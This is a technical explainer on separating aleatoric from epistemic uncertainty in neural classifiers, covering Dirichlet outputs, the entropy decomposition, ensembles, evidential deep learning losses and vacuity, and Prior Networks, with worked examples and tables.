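# Evidential Deep Learning and Ensemble Distillation: Separating Types of Uncertainty in One Forward Pass

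## Two kinds of uncertainty and how a distribution over predictions represents them

A neural network classifier assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Evidential deep learning and ensemble distribution distillation are methods for training one network to output both a prediction and how uncertain it is. They also separate uncertainty due to randomness in the labels from uncertainty due to gaps in what the network has learned. More training examples fill the gaps but don't reduce the randomness. Before these methods, the usual way to tell the two apart was to train several networks and compare their outputs, which takes several times the computation. Evidential deep learning, which dates from 2018, trains a single network on ordinary class labels. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) proposes training a single network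 to imitate several.

### What one probability vector leaves out

An ordinary classifier for K classes ends in K real numbers z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. If similar inputs have different labels, the loss is lowest when the output matches the frequencies of those labels. An output of 0.7 for "cat" should therefore mean that seven in ten such images show cats.

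Suppose a laboratory has tossed one coin a million times and found half heads, while a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. The sensible forecast for the next toss is (0.5, 0.5) for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the forecast for the first hardly changes, but the probability of heads for the second rises to 11/12, assuming every bias was equally likely at the start. This difference cannot be recovered from the pair (0.5, 0.5) alone. Similarly, when a classifier outputs equal probabilities for an image, its user cannot tell whether the image is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns an epistemic uncertainty of exactly 0 to any agent that issues a single probability vector, because the vector cannot represent uncertainty about its own probabilities.

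### Randomness and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") comes from randomness in the labels themselves. *JUCAL* (2026) explains it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true label probabilities for the input. More examples of the same sort cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge") comes from the learner's ignorance of those probabilities, and more data should reduce it. Malinin and colleagues call these data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, respectively.

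Uncertainty that more data cannot reduce may still shrink with a new measurement, such as a second camera angle, or with a larger network. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained networks of various widths on an artificial two-class problem whose true probabilities they knew. With 20,000 training examples, networks only one or two units wide remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have removed this excess, so it would have counted as noise by the usual test, but widening the network removed it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". That seems right, but it is no reason to abandon the split. The inputs and the type of network have to stay fixed when one asks what more data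 would change.

### Distributions over the simplex

The possible probability vectors for K classes form the probability simplex, which is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents equal probabilities. A softmax classifier outputs one point in the simplex. Expressing doubt about that point requires a probability distribution over the whole simplex, called a second-order distribution. This distribution is a narrow spike at 0.5 for the laboratory's coin and is spread evenly over the segment for the pocket coin.

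The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive number αₖ per class, the concentration parameter, and its density at a point p is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ−1). Write α₀ for the sum of the αₖ, the total concentration. Then

mean of pₖ: mₖ = αₖ / α₀

variance of pₖ: mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (α₀ + 1)

Dir(1,1,1) is flat over the triangle. Dir(100,100,100) has the same mean, but each probability has a standard deviation of 0.027 instead of 0.236. Parameters below 1 concentrate the mass near the edges and corners.

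A network can output a Dirichlet about as easily as a probability vector. Malinin and colleagues set αₖ = exp(zₖ), which makes the mean of the Dirichlet identical to the ordinary softmax output. Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but multiplies α₀ by e^c, so the overall level of the logits can represent epistemic uncertainty. Evidential deep learning instead adds 1 to a non-negative output per class, the "evidence", to get αₖ, and measures ignorance by the "vacuity" K/α₀. In both cases, once the mean is fixed, α₀ alone determines the spread in every direction, and Malinin and colleagues warn that a Dirichlet may be too limited to capture how an ensemble's predictions vary.

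### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a probability vector, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how undecided it is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value runs from 0 at a corner of the simplex to ln K at the centre. If p̄ is the mean of a second-order distribution, and E stands for the average over that distribution, then

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + I

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy E[H(p)] represents aleatoric uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains that fixing p removes all ignorance and leaves only the entropy of p, and because we don't know the right p, we average that entropy over the possible ones. The remainder I represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the label and p, or how much we expect to learn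 about p from seeing the label. It is never negative, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is always at least the average entropy of the individual predictions.

For a Dirichlet the expected entropy has a closed form,

E[H(p)] = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ (αₖ/α₀) ψ(αₖ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function. For whole numbers, ψ(n + 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant, and the constant cancels here. The flat Dirichlet on three classes therefore gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 1 = 0.833. Its mean is the centre of the triangle, with entropy ln 3 = 1.099, which leaves 0.265 for the mutual information.

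| Distribution | Mean | Total | Aleatoric (expected entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1,1,1) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| Dir(100,100,100) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| Dir(10,1,1) | (0.833, 0.083, 0.083) | 0.566 | 0.496 | 0.070 |

*All values in nats, rounded.*

Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) make the same prediction with the same total uncertainty. They differ only in how that total divides between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Dir(10,1,1) favours one class, yet its mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is more than twenty times that of Dir(100,100,100). This is because its total concentration is 12, compared with 300.

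Is the mutual information of a Dirichlet then just its total concentration in other units? Very nearly. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the mean and find that mutual information is approximately half the sum, over the classes, of the variance of pₖ divided by its mean. Put the Dirichlet's variance into that expression and the means drop out:

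I ≈ (K − 1) / (2(α₀ + 1))

For the three distributions in the table, this gives 0.250, 0.003 and 0.077, close to the exact figures. So whether a Dirichlet network's epistemic uncertainty is meaningful depends on whether training makes α₀ meaningful.

### Ensembles and their price

An ensemble of M networks trained for the same task gives the same quantities without a Dirichlet. The networks usually differ only in their random starting weights, though some ensembles also train each member on a different resampling of the data. Each member outputs a softmax vector for a given input, and the M vectors serve as samples from an implicit second-order distribution. The entropy of their average is the total uncertainty, the average of their entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the mutual information.

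Suppose that two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.693. Each member alone has entropy 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If both members had output (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy would still have been 0.693, but the mutual information would have been zero. Ideally, members agree wherever the training data determine the answer, including when the answer is that both classes are equally likely, and disagree on inputs unlike the training data. Malinin and colleagues present this as desired behaviour that depends on a suitable choice of prior, and no theorem guarantees it.

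An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, M sets of weights in memory and M forward passes (evaluations of a network on an input) for every prediction. This keeps M small, usually between five and ten according to Wimmer and colleagues, who point out that so few samples give a coarse picture of any distribution. Methods that train one network and then perturb it at random avoid the repeated training but still need multiple passes per prediction. Toure and Stephens used 30 per input in their study of retinal photographs. Ordinary distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's average, which needs only one pass but loses the differences between members, and therefore the mutual information. Distribution distillation is designed to preserve those differences as well.

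### Comparing distributions and judging the scores

Training one distribution to match another requires a measure of mismatch, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), with an integral in place of the sum when p and q are Dirichlets. It is zero only when p and q are equal, and it is not symmetric. In the two-member example, the divergence is 0.368 from either member to the average, but 0.511 from the average to either member. Mutual information is the mean of the member-to-average divergences, which is why it was also 0.368 above.

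The asymmetry matters when p is a fixed target and q is the model being trained. Forward KL, D(p‖q), becomes large where the target has mass and the model has almost none, so minimising it spreads the model out until it covers the whole target. Reverse KL, D(q‖p), penalises mass the model places where the target has little, and as Alamri and colleagues note, it is infinite if the target has none there. Minimising it tends to pull the model into one region where the target has a lot of mass, even if other such regions go uncovered.

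The true epistemic uncertainty of a photograph is unknown, so researchers mostly judge the measures by their usefulness, for example in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. In a typical test, researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and check whether photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, receive higher uncertainty than CIFAR-10 photographs. Epistemic uncertainty is the natural score for this task. Total entropy can mislead because it is also high for ambiguous photographs of a familiar kind.

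Selective classification, also known as selective prediction, lets a system abstain on the inputs it is most uncertain about, for example by passing them to a person. One plots the error rate on the inputs the system answers against the share of inputs it answers. Noise and ignorance are both reasons to abstain, so total uncertainty is a sensible score here.

The common summary metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (an OOD input, or a misclassified one) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three familiar inputs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.04 and 0.30, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and dividing them all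 by a thousand would not change it, so a high value is no evidence that the amounts of uncertainty are right.

### Are these the right measures?

Wimmer and colleagues doubt that the entropy decomposition properly measures the two kinds of uncertainty. They list properties that such measures should have, which they call axioms, and check the decomposition against them.

According to one axiom, epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the second-order distribution is uniform, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. Mutual information violates this axiom. For the pocket coin, with all biases equally likely, it is 0.193 nats. For a coin that certainly has either two heads or two tails, with even odds between them, it is 0.693, the highest value possible for two classes. Yet we already know a lot about the second coin, and a single toss would reveal which kind it is. The same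 pattern appears in the Dirichlet family, where Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1), which concentrates its mass near the corners of the triangle, has a mutual information of 0.844, compared with 0.265 for the flat Dirichlet. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

Their complaint about expected entropy is, I would say for practical purposes, the more serious one.

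The flat Dirichlet in the table has 0.833 nats of supposedly aleatoric uncertainty, although it describes a learner that doesn't know how noisy the labels are. This figure is an average over all the label distributions the learner considers possible, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1.099. Requiring the aleatoric and epistemic parts to sum to the total causes another problem. If a learner that has seen no data should have the maximum of both total and epistemic uncertainty, on a common scale, then the aleatoric part must be zero, however noisy the labels really are.

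Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues support this. They trained ten-member ensembles, and a less compute-intensive approximation built around a single network, on increasing fractions of two image datasets. The label noise stayed constant, yet in three of the four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data was added. In another test, they trained an ensemble on images of rectangles and then showed it irregular polygons. The aleatoric estimate rose along with the epistemic one, even though only epistemic uncertainty had increased.

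Another axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a distribution moves without changing its width. Mutual information violates it, but by less than Wimmer and colleagues report. They compare a coin whose bias is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 with one whose bias is uniform between 0.45 and 0.85, and print mutual informations of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Alamri and colleagues give 0.027 and 0.030 nats, or 0.039 and 0.043 bits. Direct integration confirms these values, so the difference is about a tenth rather than a factor of two. A further axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to grow when a distribution spreads out around a fixed mean. Mutual information always satisfies it, because such spreading leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the expected entropy, entropy being a concave function. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can violate this axiom, but their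 example compares two distributions with different means.

Alamri and colleagues defend the decomposition by deriving its measures of uncertainty from the loss chosen to judge predictions. The logarithmic loss yields entropy and mutual information, while squared loss yields variances, which do not change when a distribution moves. On this view, an axiom about moving distributions expresses a preference for a different loss. The derivation explains where the measures come from, but it does not show that they measure ignorance. Alamri and colleagues describe the measures' behaviour much as the critics do, as distance between the individual models and their average.

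Toure and Stephens argue that dependence on location is useful. The variance of a probability whose mean is 0.01 cannot exceed 0.0099, so a variance measure is close to zero for rare classes, however much the models disagree about them. Their approximation corrects for this by dividing by the mean. They concede that a rare class's exact share of the mutual information still shrinks towards zero, so the argument supports their approximation better than it supports the exact mutual information.

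Much of the dispute is about what "epistemic" should mean. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) describes two schools. One, in which it places Wimmer and colleagues, defines epistemic uncertainty by how many models a learner still considers plausible, and the other by how much those models disagree about the output. Mutual information suits only the second definition.

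Mutual information also works in practice. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) treat it as an estimate of how much a prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data. They show that this estimate can be badly wrong when there are few observations, even in simple models that permit exact calculation. Yet mutual information beat total entropy in their experiments as a rule for choosing which examples to label next. They explain that it tracks what the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters better than it tracks the effect of unlimited data. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found it the best of the epistemic measures compared for OOD detection, with CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Food101 as the in-distribution data, though a measure based on the zero-one loss was better for choosing examples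 to label. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found that mutual information did best at OOD detection, but cautions that this may depend on the kind of OOD input tested.

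## Evidence counts as a measure of ignorance

For a given mean, a Dirichlet's spread depends only on its total concentration α₀, so a network that outputs Dirichlets needs an interpretation of α₀. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, treat it as a count of observations. In Bayesian statistics, starting from the flat Dirichlet and observing n₁ labels of class 1, n₂ of class 2 and so on gives the parameters n₁ + 1, n₂ + 1, …. The pocket coin, after ten heads in a row, has parameters (11, 1). Evidential deep learning trains a network to output such counts for new inputs.

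The training loss determines the "counts" the network outputs, so the loss is the important part of the method. The network has no real tallies to learn from, because a given photograph usually appears in the training set once, with one label, or not at all.

### Evidence, belief and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues change little in an ordinary classifier. They replace the softmax with a function that never returns a negative number. Theirs was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive logits alone and turns negative ones into 0. The K outputs e₁, …, e_K are the evidence for the classes, and everything else follows by arithmetic:

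αₖ = eₖ + 1, so α₀ = K + Σ eₖ

belief in class k: bₖ = eₖ / α₀

vacuity: u = K / α₀

The terms "belief" and "vacuity" come from subjective logic, a formalism that Audun Jøsang developed to represent "I don't know" alongside probabilities. An opinion in subjective logic divides one unit of belief among the classes but may leave part of it unassigned. The vacuity is the unassigned part, so the beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1, and the vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence.

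A prediction still requires ordinary probabilities. Subjective logic obtains them by dividing the vacuity u among the K classes, equally unless there is prior reason to favour some of them. With equal shares, class k has probability bₖ + u/K = (eₖ + 1)/α₀, which is its mean under the Dirichlet.

With three classes and evidence (9, 0, 0), the Dirichlet is Dir(10, 1, 1) and α₀ = 12. The belief in the first class is 9/12 = 0.75, its predicted probability is 10/12 = 0.83, and the vacuity is 3/12 = 0.25. Evidence of (30, 30, 30) gives each class a probability of one third, just as no evidence does, but the vacuity is 0.03 instead of 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) labels the case with evidence "balanced and certain" and the case without it "balanced and uncertain".

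Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that subjective logic does not require adding exactly 1 to each class's evidence. Its general rule adds W/K, where W is a "prior weight" that the user chooses. By adding 1, Sensoy and colleagues in effect chose W = K. This choice has odd consequences when there are many classes. A hundred units of evidence for one class out of three give it a probability of 0.98 and leave a vacuity of 0.03, but the same evidence for one class out of a hundred gives a probability of 0.51 and a vacuity of 0.5.

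### The expected squared error

Write y for the label as a vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The squared error of a single probability vector p is Σ (yₖ − pₖ)². An evidential network outputs a distribution over p, so Sensoy and colleagues average this error over the Dirichlet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

E[Σ (yₖ − pₖ)²] = Σ (yₖ − mₖ)² + Σ mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1)

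where mₖ = αₖ/α₀. The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the total variance of the Dirichlet. Both are simple functions of the outputs, so training needs no sampling.

If the first class is the true one, evidence of (9, 0, 0) has a squared error of 0.042 and a variance of 0.022, for a loss of 0.064. Doubling the evidence to (18, 0, 0) lowers these to 0.014 and 0.008, for a loss of 0.022. Whenever all the evidence is for the true class, the two sums combine into

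loss = (K − 1)(K + 2) / (α₀(α₀ + 1))

This keeps falling as α₀ grows and never reaches zero, so no finite amount of evidence is best for an example that the network can classify correctly. The evidence stops growing because training ends or because of the effect on other examples that share the same weights.

The variance term, which Chen and colleagues blame, is only part of the cause. It is smallest when the Dirichlet is an infinitely thin spike, but in the example the squared error of the mean also fell by two thirds. The added 1s keep the predicted probability below 1 at any finite evidence, so evidence would keep growing even without the variance term. Their objection is stronger for ambiguous inputs. Suppose there are two classes and similar inputs carry each label half the time. Evidence of (e, e) gives the correct mean for every e, so only the variance term pushes e upwards, and it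 does so without limit. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) argues that the squared-error loss leads networks to assign massive evidence even to random noise.

Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses. One is the cross-entropy of the mean, ln α₀ − ln α_y, where α_y is the true class's parameter. The other averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet, which gives ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y). They rejected both because the beliefs were excessively high and performance was less stable, and they left the explanation to future work. A likely reason is that the logarithmic losses flatten more slowly than the squared-error loss as evidence grows. Doubling the evidence from (9, 0, 0) to (18, 0, 0) lowers the cross-entropy of the mean by 0.082 and the squared-error loss by 0.042. Doubling it again lowers them by 0.047 and 0.015.

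Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that averaging the loss over a distribution matters less as evidence accumulates. For a broad class of losses, the gap between the averaged loss and the loss of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/(α₀ + 1). With no evidence on three classes, the averaged cross-entropy is 1.50 and the cross-entropy of the mean is 1.10. With evidence (9, 0, 0), they are 0.191 and 0.182.

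For a confident prediction, therefore, α₀ affects the loss mostly through the mean, and it affects the mean only because 1 is added to the evidence. Without the 1, and with an exponential evidence function, the Dirichlet is the one Malinin and colleagues use, whose mean is the softmax output. Hayta and colleagues therefore count the ordinary softmax classifier as a simplified evidential classifier. On Google Speech Commands, a collection of short spoken words, the softmax classifier traded coverage against accuracy about as well as the original evidential method.

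### The penalty on misleading evidence

Training with the squared-error loss can leave some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to treat a large circular shape as evidence for the digit zero and is then shown a six with the same shape. If such sixes are rare, unlearning the pattern would raise the loss on zeros more than it would lower the loss on sixes. They want the total evidence to shrink to zero for any example the network cannot classify correctly, so they add a second term to the loss.

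The term starts from the predicted parameters and resets the true class's parameter to 1, which removes its evidence. Call the result α̃, with sum α̃₀. The penalty is the KL divergence from this Dirichlet to the flat one:

D = ln[ Γ(α̃₀) / (Γ(K) Π Γ(α̃ₖ)) ] + Σ (α̃ₖ − 1)(ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(α̃₀))

Γ is the gamma function, which for whole numbers gives Γ(n) = (n − 1)!. With evidence of (9, 0, 0), α̃ is (1, 1, 1) and the penalty is zero if the first class is true. If the second class is true, α̃ stays at (10, 1, 1), and a penalty of 2.29 is added to a data loss of 1.56.

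Training multiplies the penalty by a regularisation weight λ = min(1, t/10), where t is the current epoch (one pass through the training data). The weight rises by 0.1 per epoch until it reaches 1 at epoch 10, then stays there. If the penalty applied at full strength from the start, it could flatten the outputs for examples that the network gets wrong early on but would have learned to classify later.

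Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspect that this penalty confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. Near a boundary where classes overlap, some of the evidence always counts as misleading, so the penalty removes evidence there. A simple example supports their suspicion. Suppose a familiar kind of input has the first label half the time and the second label the other half. Evidence of (9, 9, 0) describes it well and has a data loss of 0.53, compared with 0.83 for no evidence. But whichever label appears, the nine units for the other class add a penalty of 2.29. At λ = 1, outputting no evidence therefore gives a lower total loss, however many such inputs the training set contains, and vacuity would be high because of label noise.

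Davies and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing each class's α₀ with its recall, the share of its examples that the network classifies correctly. They report that α₀ was closely tied to the class, and that in text classification with the language model BERT, α₀ alone predicted the class about as accurately as the network did. The pattern was weak or absent in two related methods that also train on unfamiliar inputs. The weight λ also matters. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) prove that in a version whose penalty includes the true class's evidence, λ alone determines the vacuity of every training example that the network fits perfectly.

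### Three scores for the same uncertainty

Sensoy and colleagues present vacuity as the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction. *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) uses the mutual information of the Dirichlet instead. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) also uses mutual information, under the name "distributional uncertainty". *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes the differential entropy of the Dirichlet as another common measure of distributional uncertainty. Differential entropy is the average of −ln D(p), where D is the Dirichlet's density. It is high when the density spreads over much of the simplex, and it can be negative. It differs from the entropy of the mean prediction, which measures total uncertainty.

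These scores can put the same three outputs in three different orders:

| Distribution | Evidence | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(10,1,1) | (9, 0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.070 | −2.98 |
| Dir(20,1,1) | (19, 0, 0) | 0.136 | 0.038 | −4.19 |
| Dir(8,8,8) | (7, 7, 7) | 0.125 | 0.041 | −2.06 |

*Mutual information and differential entropy in nats. Higher values mean more uncertainty in every column.*

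Vacuity depends only on the total, so it ranks Dir(8,8,8) as the least uncertain of the three. Mutual information swaps the last two, though by a small margin. Differential entropy ranks Dir(8,8,8) as the most uncertain, because a distribution in the middle of the triangle has more room to spread than one close to a corner. The choice of measure matters in OOD detection because an input with plenty of evidence divided evenly among the classes looks familiar by vacuity but unfamiliar by differential entropy.

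Vacuity also depends directly on the number of classes. Adding a fourth class with no evidence to Dir(10,1,1) raises the vacuity from 3/12 (0.25) to 4/13 (0.31). McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, proves that adding a class for every input is harmless because the order of the scores stays the same. The order can change, however, if only the unfamiliar inputs get the extra class.

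McNamara trained the language model Llama3-8B with the evidential loss to answer four-option science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, and used the harder portion of ARC, another science dataset, as the unfamiliar inputs. With four classes for both, vacuity gave an AUROC of 0.581, little better than chance. Adding an empty fifth class for only the ARC questions raised the AUROC to 0.851, and using eight classes raised it to 0.926, without changing the predictions.

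This mistake had already appeared in published work. The released code for IB-EDL, a variant of evidential deep learning for language models, scored ARC questions as if they had five options, although 99.5% of them have four. When McNamara corrected the number of options and reran the code, the AUROC on the easier portion of ARC fell from 0.961 to 0.596. On mathematics questions, which are further from the training data, the correctly matched AUROC was still 0.865. So vacuity did detect a large change of subject, but it detected a small one only weakly, which was not visible before the correction.

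### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues tested their method with LeNet, a small image network, and compared it with an ordinary softmax network, an ensemble and several approximate Bayesian methods. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the evidential network classified 99.3% of test images correctly, and the other methods scored between 99.1% and 99.5%. When trained on five of CIFAR-10's ten categories, the evidential network reached 83%, ahead of the softmax network at 76% and the ensemble at 79%, and one point behind the best two methods.

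To test unfamiliar inputs, Sensoy and colleagues showed letters to the MNIST networks and images from the five categories left out of training to the CIFAR networks. None of the available classes is correct for these images, so the ideal output is equal probabilities for all classes. They plotted how the entropy of each network's predicted probabilities was distributed, and the evidential network came much closer to the maximum than its competitors.

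These plots are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. They cover only the unfamiliar images, so a network with high uncertainty on every input would also do well on them. They also show the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures total uncertainty. Sensoy and colleagues used entropy to compare the methods fairly, because the others do not produce a vacuity value, but the OOD tests therefore did not examine whether the network can distinguish ignorance from noise.

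They did use vacuity to decide which test images to reject. As they lowered the maximum vacuity allowed, accuracy on the remaining images rose, eventually reaching 100%. They also gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. The softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

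The last experiments used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. A network with dropout, which switches off random units on each pass, kept the highest accuracy on altered digits but stayed confident when it was wrong. The evidential network was less accurate, but its predictions had high entropy when it was wrong. Results at a larger scale have been less favourable. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that evidential deep learning did worse at selective prediction than an ordinary single network.

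### The zero-evidence problem

Evidential networks can also have trouble learning the classes. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) trained an evidential network with ReLU and the squared-error loss on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. It reached 36% accuracy, almost 40 percentage points below a softmax network.

They traced the failure to the gradient, the quantity that determines how far each training example moves the network's weights. The gradient for logit zₖ is a product of two factors:

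∂loss/∂zₖ = (∂loss/∂eₖ) × (∂eₖ/∂zₖ)

With ReLU, the second factor is zero whenever the logit is negative. If all K logits are negative, the network outputs no evidence for any class, and the example has no effect on the weights, whatever its label. A softmax network with cross-entropy loss has the gradient pₖ − yₖ. If it gives the true class a probability of 0.01, the gradient for that class is −0.99, close to the largest possible in magnitude.

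An evidential network should output zero evidence for an input it has learned nothing about. But it learns nothing from training examples with zero evidence, which are the ones it could learn the most from. Because all inputs share the same weights, updates from other examples may move these out of the zero-evidence region, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) trained a ReLU network on four MNIST digits. Two of them ended up with zero evidence, and accuracy stayed at 50% for the rest of the 100 training steps. A softmax network soon classified all four correctly.

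Two other common choices for the evidence function are the exponential, exp(z), and softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)). Neither returns zero, but their slopes approach zero as the logit falls. At z = −5 both slopes are about 0.007. Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential because its slope is larger than softplus's by a factor of 1 + exp(z). For negative logits that factor is below 2, and it approaches 1 as the logit falls, so the advantage shrinks as the slopes do. The exponential has a clearer advantage when a network has a lot of evidence for a wrong class. With the cross-entropy of the mean as the loss, the gradient that would correct such an error approaches zero for ReLU and softplus, but approaches the softmax gradient for the exponential.

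Having many classes shrinks the first factor too. For an example with no evidence, the squared-error loss initially falls by 0.49 per unit of evidence for the true class when there are three classes, but by only 0.02 when there are a hundred. The KL penalty worsens the problem by removing evidence for wrong classes without adding any for the right one, which moves badly classified examples towards the zero-evidence region.

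The remedy is an extra loss term, which Pandey and Yu introduced for the exponential evidence function and Pandey and colleagues extended to others. The term is −u·z_y when the true class's logit z_y is negative and zero otherwise. The vacuity u is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient for negative z_y is −u. An example with no evidence has u = 1, so its true class gets a gradient of −1, about as strong as in a softmax network, and the effect fades as evidence builds up. They also propose an evidence function that equals exp(z) for negative logits and z + 1 for positive ones, so that large logits don't produce enormous evidence.

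Pandey and colleagues compared these versions on four datasets, with the cross-entropy of the mean as the data loss:

| Dataset | ReLU | Softplus | Softplus + term | Exponential | Exponential + term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.1 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

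*Test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.*

Almost all of the improvement comes from dropping ReLU. The extra term adds at most about 0.6 of a point, but it matters much more under a strong KL penalty. On CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight of 1, accuracy was 34.3% without the term and about 70% with it, although the network trained with the term was badly underconfident, and its average confidence was 26 points below its accuracy. The term also helped when labelled images were scarce. A large pretrained network given five images of each CIFAR-100 category reached 77.0% with the exponential and the term, and 49.1% with the exponential alone. The ReLU version got 1%, which is chance for a hundred classes.

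Pandey and colleagues also report better OOD detection. For the networks trained on five images per category, again with a penalty weight of 1, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 photographs from SVHN house numbers rose from 0.633 to 0.882. The score was 1 minus the highest predicted probability, which, like the entropy in the 2018 experiments, reflects total uncertainty. Vacuity itself worked as a rejection rule for networks trained on one image per category, whose accuracy was roughly 50% overall and above 90% on images with vacuity below 0.6. But the vacuity values depended heavily on the penalty weight. Without the penalty, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network gave low vacuity to nearly every test image, including those it misclassified.

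## Where low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is supposed to come from

The evidential loss is a sum over labelled training examples, so it does not constrain the output for inputs unlike any of them. The KL penalty also acts only on training examples, so nothing in the loss ensured that the 2018 networks would give high-entropy predictions for letters and left-out categories, as they did.

The usual architecture makes the gap worse. A network with ReLU units divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input moving away from the data in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the logits change at a constant rate. Suppose the evidence for one of two classes is 3 at the edge of the training data and grows in proportion to distance, while the evidence for the other is zero. At a hundred times that distance, the evidence for the first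 class is 300 and the vacuity has fallen from 0.4 to 0.007, although the input is much less like the training data.

To have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, a model needs information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, add examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training set. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, instead estimate how much training data lies near each input and use that as the evidence. Both methods need only one forward pass per prediction.

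### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet with αₖ = exp(zₖ). Ordinary cross-entropy training leaves its total concentration undetermined, as Malinin and Gales point out, because that loss depends only on the mean. They therefore give the network whole Dirichlets as targets. The target for a familiar image is a sharp peak in the corner of the simplex that belongs to its label, and the target for an OOD image is the flat Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, write the targets as follows:

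familiar input with label c: β + 1 for class c, 1 for every other class

OOD input: 1 for every class

The number β is a setting chosen by hand, such as 100. Training minimises the average KL divergence between target and output over the familiar images, plus a weighted average of the same divergence over the OOD images.

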